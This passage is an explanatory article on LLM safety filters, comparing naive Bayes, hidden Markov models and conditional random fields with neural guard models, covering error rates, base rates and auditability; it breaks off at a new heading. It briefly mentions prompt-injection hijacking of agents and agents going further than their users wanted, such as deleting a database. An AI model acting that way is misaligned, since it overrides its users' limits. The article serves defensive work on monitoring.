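# Structured probabilistic models and neural classifiers as auditable safety filters

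## What a safety filter does and how it is judged

A safety filter labels an input, output or action as safe or unsafe so that the system around it can allow the item, block it or pass it to a person. Spam filters do this for email, and intrusion detection systems do it for records of computer network activity. More recently, developers have put such filters around large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. These filters are usually called "guards" or "guardrails".

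Two kinds of model can do the labelling. A structured probabilistic model specifies its variables, how they depend on each other, and with what probabilities or weights. A simple example is naive Bayes, a standard spam-filtering method that uses a table of how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. A neural guard is a neural network, usually a language model that its developers have trained further on labelled examples. It stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, and in general no single weight represents a word or a rule.

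### Where the filter sits

An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model. If the model is an agent, which carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software, the input filter can also check the web pages, files and other data those tools return. An output filter checks the model's answer, or the command an agent is about to run. Output filters tend to take more time and computation because they have to wait for the model and then process more text, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Many products combine several checks. For example, LlamaFirewall, a toolkit listed in *guardscope* (2026), combines a detector for attempts to trick the model, a check against the agent's stated goal, and a scanner for insecure code.

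An answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful next to its question. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first used separate classifiers for requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. Human testers trying to break the older system had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. Against the new one they found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The new system used roughly 50% more computation.

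Judging an agent's actions is a different task from judging text. Llama Guard, a family of neural guards from Meta, reads messages for harmful content. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that its verdict on a command that wipes a whole file system will depend on the surrounding text, not on the fact that the command can't be undone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but 54% on AgentDojo, a test suite in which planted instructions are meant to hijack an agent. It wrongly blocked about 9% of harmless items in both tests.

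### The two errors

A filter can flag something harmless (a false positive) or pass something harmful (a false negative). False positives often come from a word that looks alarming out of context. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks how not to "bomb" a test. Some false positives are more serious. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, two of the models flagged a message whose writer said that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing.

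The harm from each type of error depends on what happens after the filter's decision. On a public chatbot, a false positive turns away a legitimate user, and *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that real services often need to keep such errors below 1% of harmless queries. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a false positive blocks a harmless command and the agent usually finds another way on the next try, while a false negative can let the agent delete a database.

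Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both error rates for the filter that approves the agent's commands. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands. A slower second stage, which re-examines only what the first has flagged, reduced this to 0.4%, but the complete filter then missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later study that compared the filter with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one planted dangerous command among their approval prompts. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the filter stopped 89%. The gap is very wide, although the testers were working in a mock environment with less to lose than in real use, and the company was testing its own product.

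Four counts give all the usual measures: true positives (TP, harmful and flagged), false negatives (FN, harmful and missed), false positives (FP, harmless and flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless and passed).

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter catches: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP).
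- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

Most filters produce a score, and an operator chooses the threshold above which the filter raises a flag. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate, and a fair comparison holds one of the two fixed. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), for example, compares monitors at the same false-positive rate. The ranking of two filters can also change with the threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, letting a model reason before its verdict improved overall accuracy but lowered recall at the strict thresholds that services need.

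Labelling mistakes in the test data affect all of these measures too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) re-examines the items labelled harmful that its neural guard had passed as harmless, and judges that 77% of them were mislabelled. *GLiGuard* (2026) also reports disputable labels among its guard's false positives. In both cases the developers were judging their own guard's errors, so the exact shares deserve some suspicion. Still, a gap of a point or two between guards on a public benchmark may be due to labelling.

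### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The filter catches 90 of the harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of the day's 10,089 flags, only 90 are correct, which is fewer than 1 in 100.

The same filter looks excellent on a balanced test set:

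| Measure | Test set: 100 harmful, 100 harmless | One day: 100 harmful, 999,900 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy (share of all labels that are right) | 94.5% | 99.0% |

Recall and the false-positive rate do not change, because each is calculated from only one class of item. Precision and F1 fall sharply because they depend on the base rate, the share of items that are harmful. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, calls F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgement, but that holds only for traffic with the same share of harmful items as the test. Accuracy rises, but it is misleading here because a filter that let everything through would score 99.99%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy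 for this reason.

The base-rate argument comes from intrusion detection. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine. The journal version, published a year later, also cited studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false, though Axelsson noted that nobody had run such an experiment in intrusion detection.

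Better recall hardly improves precision. In the example above, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 1 harmless request in 11,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system flags 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. That is 500 flags per million requests instead of 3,800. If 100 of those million requests were harmful, at most one in five of the newest system's flags could be correct.

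*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) calculates what share of alerts would be correct for filters that watch coding agents. A set of 847 hand-written text patterns had 86.1% recall and a 77.8% false-positive rate. An LLM judge had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. If 8.1% of runs went wrong, about 9% of the pattern filter's alerts would be correct, compared with 60% of the judge's. But that base rate is generous to the filters. If one run in 10,000 went wrong, fewer than 1 in 500 of the judge's alerts would be correct.

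Filtering twice can raise precision. Among the 10,089 flagged requests in the example, roughly 1 in 112 is harmful, so a second filter starts from a far higher base rate than the first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 true flags and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, raising precision to 45%. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same items, so the gain is smaller in practice. The second filter also lowers recall in practice, as the two stages in Claude Code illustrate.

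Another way to reduce false positives is to scan fewer people. This is part of the European Union's dispute over "chat control", a set of proposals on searching private messages for child abuse material. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* attributes the volume of false positives to the choice to scan everyone instead of a targeted group, which sets the base rate. It treats the problem as reducible through better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers.

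### Generative and discriminative models

The base-rate calculation applies Bayes' rule, and generative models apply the same rule to the text itself. A generative model estimates how probable the text would be in an unsafe message and in a safe one, and divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. Multiplying that ratio by the odds that a message is unsafe before its text is considered gives the odds for this message. The base rate is therefore a separate number that an operator can inspect and change. A discriminative model predicts the label directly from the text. It learns the boundary between the classes, and its learned parameters reflect the mix of safe and unsafe examples in its training data.

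Azeraf (2020), in *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier*, follows the usual division of common methods into generative and discriminative. Naive Bayes and the hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats a message as the visible output of a chain of unseen states, are generative. Logistic regression, the conditional random field (CRF) and neural networks used as classifiers are discriminative. Azeraf then shows that naive Bayes also fits the discriminative definition, so the distinction is less strict than it appears in textbooks.

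*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes, a generative classifier, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, and usually fewer. But naive Bayes can get close to its own best performance with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of features. Naive Bayes can therefore perform better when data are scarce, with logistic regression overtaking it as data increase. This matters for safety filters because examples of a new kind of harm are usually scarce.

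Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison on nine text datasets with transformers, the type of network behind current LLMs. The old pattern held only in part. Among the smallest models, the generative ones did not lead even when examples were few, and the discriminative one did best once there was enough data. Among 12-layer models, two generative designs led when examples were few, but a third design, trained to fill in masked words, did best with plenty of data. The team classifies this third design as "pseudo-generative".

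Whether a model is generative or discriminative does not determine whether a person can read it. A person can read a logistic regression model, which is discriminative, but not a 12-layer transformer that computes the probability of a text, which is generative.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a filter "transparent" or "trustworthy" may have any of five things in mind.

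The first is readable parts. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) uses logistic regression because each coefficient shows how much a feature contributes to the result. But an LLM determines whether each feature is present in the text, and the coefficients don't show how it reached that judgment. Turning raw text into the named facts that a readable model uses is called grounding, and it can go wrong even when the model itself is clear.

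A decision is auditable if an outsider can reproduce it and trace it to its cause. This requires a suitable model and records of the exact input, the filter version and the threshold in force at the time. Even a readable filter would fail an audit if its operator kept no logs. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a rule-based check on agents' commands that produces a cryptographically signed record of each decision.

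If a filter is calibrated, about 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are unsafe. When Kasa and colleagues made their models larger, calibration stayed flat or got worse.

Resistance to adversaries means that the filter keeps working when someone is trying to get past it. Readability can help or hurt this resistance, since a table of word weights is as useful to a spammer as to an auditor. Provable behaviour is a stricter standard, which requires a mathematical proof that the filter has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A high benchmark score, even on a benchmark full of attacks, covers only the inputs tested.

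Naive Bayes has the first property but often lacks the third, because it treats every word as independent evidence. Suppose that "wire" and "transfer" are each ten times as common in fraudulent mail as in ordinary mail, and that they nearly always appear together. The pair should then multiply the odds of fraud by about ten, but naive Bayes multiplies them by a hundred. Starting from even odds, the filter reports a 99% probability of fraud when the correct figure is about 91%. Anyone can look up the two numbers that produced this error.

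HaloGuard 1.0 is an open-weight guard, so anyone may download it, run it on their own machine, test it for as long as they like and keep a fixed copy. This helps an auditor reproduce a verdict, but the auditor still cannot tell from the weights what caused it.

So the question is whether a readable model makes a better safety component (a term with its own meaning in law), and how much detection accuracy it loses. The *StepShield* result suggests that the loss can be large, since the 847 readable patterns raised false alarms on harmless runs about 14 times as often as the LLM judge did. But those patterns are a poor substitute for a probabilistic model, because each one either matches or doesn't, and nothing weighs a match against the rest of the evidence. Researchers are again considering filters that do weigh the evidence for use with language models. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard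 Your LLM?* (2025) proposes classifiers built on counts of words and short character strings, which give calibrated scores and can run on an ordinary processor.

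## How naive Bayes, hidden Markov models and conditional random fields score a message

Naive Bayes needs only word counts. A hidden Markov model also accounts for the order of words or actions, and a conditional random field can use almost any property of a message as evidence. Each addition lets a model capture more but gives an auditor more numbers to read, and their meaning is less obvious.

### Naive Bayes

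Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, date the method to 1961, when Maron devised it to sort documents by subject. Its input is a "bag of words", which records how often each word occurs in a message and ignores where. The filter starts from the prior odds of spam, which reflect the base rate, and multiplies them by one likelihood ratio for each word. Long products of small probabilities soon become too small for a computer to represent, so programs add logarithms instead:

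log-odds of spam = log( P(spam) / P(ordinary) ) + the sum, over every word in the message, of log( P(word given spam) / P(word given ordinary) )

If the total is above zero, the message is more likely to be spam than not. The two classes could also be harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot.

Naive Bayes is trained by counting. The prior is the share of training messages in each class, and the probability of a word in a class is its count in that class divided by the class's total word count. A word that never occurs in the spam examples would have zero probability in spam, and because the method multiplies probabilities, that one word would rule out spam regardless of the rest of the message. The usual fix is add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to every word count and the size of the vocabulary to every class's total. Words that occur in neither class are ignored.

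Suppose that a developer trains a filter on 400 spam messages and 600 ordinary ones. They contain 20,000 words of spam and 30,000 words of ordinary mail, with a vocabulary of 10,000 different words, so after smoothing the totals are 30,000 and 40,000. "Claim" occurs 59 times in the spam and 7 times in the ordinary mail. Its smoothed probabilities are 60/30,000 = 0.002 and 8/40,000 = 0.0002, a ratio of 10. With similar invented counts for the other words, the message "Claim your prize before lunch" gets this score:

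| Term | Count in spam | Count in ordinary mail | Factor on the odds | Logarithm (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 400 messages | 600 messages | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| claim | 59 | 7 | 10 | +2.30 |
| your | 299 | 199 | 2 | +0.69 |
| prize | 89 | 3 | 30 | +3.40 |
| before | 29 | 79 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| lunch | 0 | 39 | 0.033 | −3.40 |
| Total | | | 6.7 | +1.90 |

Odds of 6.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 87%. The five words together multiply the prior odds by 10. If the operator knows that only 1 message in 100 is spam in real traffic, the prior odds become 1 to 99 and the same message has about a 9% probability of being spam.

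A decision takes one look-up and one addition per word. *Text Classification and Naive Bayes*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, recommends the method to beginners partly because a person can do the calculation by hand and see which factors mattered. In the table above, an auditor can see that "lunch" exactly cancelled "prize", and can check the training mail to judge whether 39 occurrences of "lunch" justify this. The total is still prone to the overconfidence seen earlier with "wire" and "transfer".

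Jurafsky and Martin's worked example also shows that a bag of words leaves out word order. They train on five one-line film reviews, three negative and two positive, and then score "predictable with no fun". The word "with" is not in the training reviews, so it is ignored. "Predictable" and "no" each multiply the odds of a negative review by 1.7, and "fun" multiplies them by 0.43. With prior odds of 3 to 2, the result is 1.9 to 1 in favour of negative. This is correct, but "fun" counted as praise because the input doesn't record that "no" came just before it. A safety filter can make more serious mistakes of this kind, because a warning never to send anyone your bank password contains nearly the same words as a message asking for it.

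A common way to handle negation is to mark every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "fun" after "no" becomes a separate vocabulary entry with its own counts. Another variant counts each word at most once per message, which often works better for judging sentiment. When labelled examples are scarce, a developer can treat all the words on a list as one feature. Jurafsky and Martin mention a 6,885-word sentiment lexicon that researchers use this way. This shrinks the table of counts to a few rows, but someone has to take responsibility for what is on the list.

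### Hidden Markov models

Naive Bayes gives "read the file, then send it" the same score as "send it, then read the file", but an HMM can score them differently. The HMM's input is a sequence of symbols, which may be words, an agent's commands or system calls (a program's requests to the operating system).

Three tables describe the chain of unseen states that produces these symbols. One gives the probability of starting in each state, another the probability of moving from each state to each other state (the transitions), and the last the probability that each state produces each symbol (the emissions). Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, set out the two assumptions behind these tables: a state depends only on the state before it, and a symbol depends only on the current state. The probability of a particular path through the states, together with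 the symbols, is then a plain product:

P(states, symbols) = the product, over every step t, of P(state t given state t−1) × P(symbol t given state t)

Nobody observes the path, so the probability of the symbols alone is the sum of this product over every possible path. For a sequence of 1,000 system calls and a model with 40 states, the number of paths has more than 1,600 digits. The forward recursion gets the same sum with about 1.6 million multiplications. It stores one number for each state at each step:

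forward(t, j) = P(symbol t given state j) × the sum, over every state i, of forward(t−1, i) × P(state j given state i)

Here forward(t, j) is the probability of seeing the first t symbols and being in state j at step t. Adding up the values for all states at the last step gives the probability of the whole sequence. The algorithm saves computation by grouping paths that reach the same state at the same step and extending them together. Sutton and McCallum refer readers to Rabiner's tutorial on HMMs for a fuller account.

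To use HMMs as a filter, a developer can train one on normal sessions and another on attacks, run the forward recursion on both, and divide one result by the other. Take two symbols, R when a program reads a file and S when it sends data out, and two states, A and B. In both models the program starts in A. State A emits R with probability 0.9 and S with probability 0.1, and state B emits R with probability 0.2 and S with probability 0.8. Only the transitions differ:

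| Transition | Normal model | Attack model |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A to B | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B to B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The sequence to score is R, S, S. The program must start in state A, so both models give R a probability of 0.9 at the first step. The recursion gives the later values. For example, the normal model's value for state B at the third step is 0.8 × (0.081 × 0.1 + 0.072 × 0.5) = 0.03528.

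| Symbol | Normal: A | Normal: B | Normal: sum | Attack: A | Attack: B | Attack: sum | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| S | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.153 | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.405 | 2.6 |
| S | 0.01089 | 0.03528 | 0.04617 | 0.00585 | 0.2772 | 0.28305 | 6.1 |

The attack model makes this sequence about 6.1 times as probable as the normal model does. If 1% of sessions are attacks, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the odds after the evidence are about 0.062, so the probability of an attack rises only to about 5.8%. With these models, the program would have to read once and then send seven times in a row before an attack became more likely than not.

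An auditor can use the last column to divide the score among the symbols, much as with naive Bayes. The R contributed nothing, the first S multiplied the odds by 2.6 and the second by 2.3. But the factor for an S depends on everything that came before it. Naive Bayes would give R, R, S, S and R, S, R, S the same score because they contain the same symbols, whereas here their likelihood ratios are 4.3 and 3.6.

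After R, S, S, the probability that the program is in B is 98% under the attack model and 76% under the normal model, so it would be a mistake to call B the "attack state". The models differ in how soon a program reaches B and how long it stays there.

A single HMM can also serve as a filter if one of its states is dangerous. The filter then raises an alarm when the probability of being in that state, given everything observed so far, passes a threshold. Van der Maas and Junges (2025) illustrate this in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* with a car that may be on a dry road, on ice or off the road. Its sensor can detect a dry road but cannot tell ice from having left the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 10%. After a second "icy", it is 13/22, or 59%. An auditor can understand this model quite easily because its designers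 chose and named the states.

In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999), Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter trained each HMM on normal runs of one program and flagged any system call that the model could produce only through a transition or emission with a probability below a set threshold. This measure works while the program is still running and, unlike the likelihood of the whole sequence, does not depend on the length of the run. An auditor can also see which call set off the alarm. Such a filter needs no examples of attacks, but it measures only how unusual a call is, and an unusual call may be harmless.

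### Training an HMM without knowing its states

If the state at every step is labelled, an HMM can be trained by counting, as naive Bayes is. When the states are unlabelled, as they usually are, the standard method is the Baum-Welch algorithm, which starts with guessed tables, often random ones. It calculates how probable each path is under those tables and uses these probabilities to estimate how often the system made each transition and emitted each symbol in each state. It then replaces the tables with the estimated proportions and repeats the procedure.

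Under the normal model, four paths could have produced the sequence R, S, S: A-B-B with a probability of 0.62, A-A-A with 0.16, A-A-B with 0.14 and A-B-A with 0.08. Three of these contain one move from A to B, so the expected number of such moves is 0.62 + 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.84. The expected number of moves from A to A is 2 × 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.46. After one pass, the new probability of moving from A to B is therefore 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.46), or about 0.65, up from 0.1. The same calculation raises the probability of staying in B from 0.5 to 0.89.

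So a single pass over this one sequence gives the normal model roughly the attack model's transition table. Real training pools the expected counts from many sequences, so each one has less influence, but undetected attacks in the "normal" training data still shift the tables in this direction.

Long sequences have too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the expected counts by combining the forward values with backward values, which give the probability of all the later symbols from each state. No pass can lower the likelihood of the training data, but the process can stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the tables helps even though a better set of tables exists. Two developers who train on the same data from different random starts may therefore end up with different models.

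Training also takes a lot of computation. Each pass over a sequence of T symbols takes a number of operations proportional to T times the square of the number of states. Warrender and colleagues needed about two months to train the HMM for their largest data set on the computers of the time, while the three simpler methods in their comparison took a few hours each. They periodically checked the model against a second set of normal runs and stopped training when the likelihood of that set no longer improved. Checking new activity took much less computation because only a few states were usually possible at any one moment.

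### Conditional random fields

An HMM needs an emission probability for whatever it observes. This is simple when each observation is one word or one system call. But a developer may also want to use whether a word is in capitals, whether it belongs to a web link, its last three letters and the words on either side of it. These properties overlap and depend on each other, so an HMM would need a probability for every combination of them or would have to assume they are independent. Assuming independence would double-count evidence, as naive Bayes does.

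Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira (2001), in *Conditional Random Fields*, avoided the problem by leaving the probability of the input out of the model. A CRF gives only the probability of the labels for an input that is already there to read:

P(labels given message) = exp(score of these labels) / Z(message)

The score is a sum of feature weights. A feature is usually a yes-or-no statement about the current label, the label before it and any part of the message. Dividing by Z(message), the sum of exp(score) over every possible labelling of the message, makes the probabilities add up to 1. This model is a linear-chain CRF, in which a feature can involve only neighbouring labels. With only one label for the whole message, the formula reduces to logistic regression, so a CRF is useful when a filter has to label parts, such as the sentences of an email or the steps of an agent's run.

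Consider the message "Your account is locked. Pay the fee at this link." A filter is to label each sentence safe or unsafe, and training has produced these (invented) weights:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| The label is "unsafe" | −1.5 |
| The label is "unsafe" and the sentence mentions an account | +1.0 |
| The label is "unsafe" and the sentence asks for payment | +1.5 |
| The label is "unsafe" and the sentence refers to a link | +1.0 |
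| This label and the one before it are both "unsafe" | +1.0 |

Labelling the first sentence unsafe scores −1.5 + 1.0 = −0.5. Labelling the second unsafe scores −1.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 1.0, and if both are unsafe the last feature adds another 1.0. A safe label scores 0. There are four possible labellings:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | 1.00 | 11% |
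| safe | unsafe | 1.0 | 2.72 | 31% |
| unsafe | safe | −0.5 | 0.61 | 7% |
| unsafe | unsafe | 1.5 | 4.48 | 51% |

The normalising sum is 8.81, the total of the fourth column. The sentence about a locked account would have a 38% chance of being unsafe by itself. Next to a demand for payment, that chance rises to 58%, and an auditor can trace the increase to the weight in the last row of the feature table. However, the weights do not cover the grounding, so an auditor cannot use the sum to detect a mistake about whether a sentence "asks for payment".

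A message of 30 sentences has more than a billion possible labellings, too many for a program to list. Viterbi decoding finds the best one with a recursion like the forward recursion, but takes a maximum instead of a sum. For each label at each position, the program stores the best score of any labelling that ends there and the previous label that led to it. In the example, the best scores after the first sentence are 0 for "safe" and −0.5 for "unsafe". Labelling the second sentence "unsafe" gives a total of 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 if the first is "safe", or −0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 1.5 if the first is "unsafe". The program keeps the 1.5 and records "unsafe" as the previous label. Labelling the second sentence "safe" gives 0 at best. The program picks the highest final score, 1.5, and follows the stored labels back to get "unsafe, unsafe".

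Sutton and McCallum explain that the forward recursion, which computes the normalising sum, and Viterbi decoding both carry over from HMMs to conditional random fields, and only the transition weights change. Computing time again grows with the length of the sequence and the square of the number of labels, plus the time needed to evaluate the features. A record of the decision should include the probability as well as the labels, because Viterbi decoding returns "unsafe, unsafe" whether that labelling has a probability of 51% or 99%.

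### Why overlapping features do no harm in a CRF

Suppose that requests for payment and links nearly always appear together. Naive Bayes or an HMM has to model how often they do, or ignore the connection and get the odds wrong. A CRF doesn't need this frequency, because it doesn't affect the choice between labels. Including it would multiply exp(score) for every labelling by the same number. The normalising sum would be multiplied by that number too, so it would cancel. Sutton and McCallum give the example of a word's capitalisation and its ending. They find it hard to imagine how anyone would model the dependence between the two, and see no reason to try, since the sentence is always given.

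Naive Bayes estimates each word's probabilities separately, by counting, whereas CRF training adjusts all the weights together to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. It raises a feature's weight if the feature occurs more often in the correctly labelled data than the model currently predicts, and lowers the weight if it occurs less often. If two features always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects a prediction, so training fits that sum and doesn't count the same evidence twice.

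When every label in the training data is known, any maximum that CRF training reaches is the best possible, which is not guaranteed for an HMM with unseen states. Training is slow, however, because each round runs the forward and backward recursions on every example. In one of Lafferty and colleagues' experiments, a CRF needed 1,000 rounds even when it started from the weights of a simpler model. When it started from zero, it had not converged after 2,000.

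That experiment measured how much the extra features reduce errors when giving each word of a large collection of English text one of 45 grammatical tags. With only the words and the neighbouring tags as evidence, the HMM mislabelled 5.69% of words and the CRF 5.55%. Lafferty and colleagues then added a few spelling features to the CRF, such as whether a word begins with a capital, contains a hyphen or ends in "-ing", and its error rate fell to 4.27%. On words that had not occurred in the training text, the plain CRF was slightly worse than the HMM, with 48% errors against 46%, but the spelling features cut its error rate to 24%. Nearly all the improvement over the HMM came from the CRF's freedom to add evidence rather than from the change of formula.

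Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2023), in *Linear chain conditional random fields, hidden Markov models, and related classifiers*, prove that for every basic linear-chain CRF there is an HMM that gives the labels the same probabilities. They conclude that in some situations researchers had no need to abandon HMMs for CRFs. Sutton and McCallum describe the same relationship between naive Bayes and logistic regression, which can draw the same boundaries between classes but differ in how they learn their parameters. An HMM may therefore do as well as a CRF in a filter that observes one symbol at a time, and unlike a CRF, it also provides the probability of the sequence itself.

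The normalising sum has to run over whole labellings. An earlier design, the maximum entropy Markov model, made the probabilities add up to 1 separately at each step, so a state with only one possible successor had to pass all its probability to that successor, even when the evidence was strongly against it. Lafferty and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data in which a model had to distinguish noisy versions of "rib" and "rob". The older model had an error rate of 42%, compared with 4.6% for the CRF. In a filter with this flaw, the early part of a message could fix the reading, and later evidence against it would have no effect.

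### How much a person can read

A model that scores messages by their words may have 100,000 weights. An auditor who spent ten seconds on each would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. Explaining a single decision takes far less time, because naive Bayes scores a 50-word message using at most 50 of those weights and the prior. It is harder to check that no weight is badly wrong, for example that none counts the name of a religion as evidence of harm. The auditor has to search for such weights and needs some idea of what to look for.

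CRFs can be much larger. Sutton and McCallum cite one with 3.8 million features, which its developers needed to match the best results of the time on a standard language task. Many of those features never occur in the training data but can still receive negative weights, which make unseen combinations of words and labels less probable. A strong weight may therefore reflect an absence of examples. A penalty during training can force most weights to zero. In the most favourable cases, researchers kept about 1% of the features and got comparable performance, though 1% of 3.8 million would still be 38,000 features.

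The meaning of a CRF weight also depends on which other features are present. Suppose the developer of the two-sentence filter added a feature for "contains a web address" alongside "refers to a link", and the two always occurred together. Training with the usual penalty on large weights would split the link's weight of 1.0 roughly equally between them. Someone reading the list might conclude that neither matters much, although together they have the same effect as before. In naive Bayes, adding a word to the vocabulary hardly changes the entries for the others. This makes its table easier to read, but it also causes the model to count the same evidence twice.

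HMMs have fewer parameters, but these are harder to interpret. Warrender and colleagues mostly used models with 40 states, because their programs used about 40 different system calls, and allowed a transition from every state to every other. Such a model has 40 × 40 transition probabilities and 40 × 40 emission probabilities, about 3,200 in total, which an auditor could read in a day. But the learned states have no names. Swapping A and B throughout the two small models above would leave the probability of every sequence unchanged, so the calculation doesn't determine what either state stands for. An auditor has to guess from the symbols a state tends to emit and the states that tend to follow it. A state that emits a dozen system calls with similar probabilities may have no simple description.

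Developers can name some states in advance. When Warrender and colleagues modelled a printing program, they found that randomly initialised HMMs used most of their states on the long runs of alternating "read" and "write" calls, which vary with the length of the document. They set up one state for "read" and one for "write", linked them in a loop, and let training fill in the others, which began with random values and no names. Accuracy improved because those other states were free to represent the rest of the program's behaviour.

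## How neural guard models reach a verdict and what an auditor can trace

At ten seconds each, an auditor could read every probability in one of Warrender and colleagues' HMMs in a day. A small neural guard has about 400 million weights, which would take 125 years to read at that pace without a break, and hardly any of them stands for a word or a rule. The auditor has to work from the guard's inputs, its outputs and any intermediate numbers it produces, which depend on its design.

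### An encoder with a classification head

All the designs below first split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a token's vector takes in information from the vectors of other tokens. Unlike naive Bayes, these models can therefore represent "bomb" differently by the last layer depending on whether "exam" or "airport" is nearby.

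An encoder can process each token using the text both before and after it. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. LeanGuard combines information from all the tokens into one vector, and three small classifiers, or "heads", each multiply that vector by their own weights. One head classifies the request as harmful or not, another does the same for the answer, and the third classifies the answer as complying or refusing.

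Each head produces two scores. The program converts them to probabilities with softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 1.5 for "harmful" and −0.5 for "harmless" give an 88% probability of "harmful". The head amounts to a logistic regression, so an auditor can divide its score exactly among the components of the vector, but nobody knows what the components mean.

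An encoder reaches its verdict in a single pass, so it needs much less computation than a model that writes text one token at a time. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) places encoder guards in a practical middle tier between narrow classifiers and large generative moderators. These guards can only read a fixed amount of text. Na found that 512 tokens were enough to match a larger guard on public benchmarks, but a filter with that limit ignores everything after the 512th token, so an auditor needs to know where it stopped reading.

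### A language model that emits a verdict token

A generative language model predicts the next token of a text. To use one as a guard, a developer writes a template that contains instructions, a list of forbidden categories and the message, and trains the model to continue with "safe" or "unsafe". In *Llama Guard* (2023), an early example, the categories and their descriptions are in the template, so an operator can replace them without retraining the model.

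The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks out the two that matter:

P(unsafe) = exp(logit of "unsafe") / ( exp(logit of "unsafe") + exp(logit of "safe") )

If the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" are 6 and 4, softmax over those two tokens gives "unsafe" a probability of 88%. Softmax over the whole vocabulary might instead give "unsafe" 70% and "safe" 9.5%, with the remainder spread over thousands of tokens that are not verdicts. With a threshold of 0.8, the first calculation blocks the message and the second lets it through, although the model's output is identical. Neither figure can be read as a frequency of harm until someone has checked the guard's calibration.

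*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reserves one token for each category of risk. The first token the guard generates is the verdict, its probability among the category tokens is the confidence, and the operator can set a different threshold for each category. For example, the guard might put 45% on "economic crimes", 35% on "property infringement" and 20% on "safe". With thresholds of 0.5, the message passes because no single category reaches its threshold, even though 80% of the probability is on harmful ones. An auditor should ask for the whole distribution, not just the winning category.

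### A reasoning guard that reads a written policy

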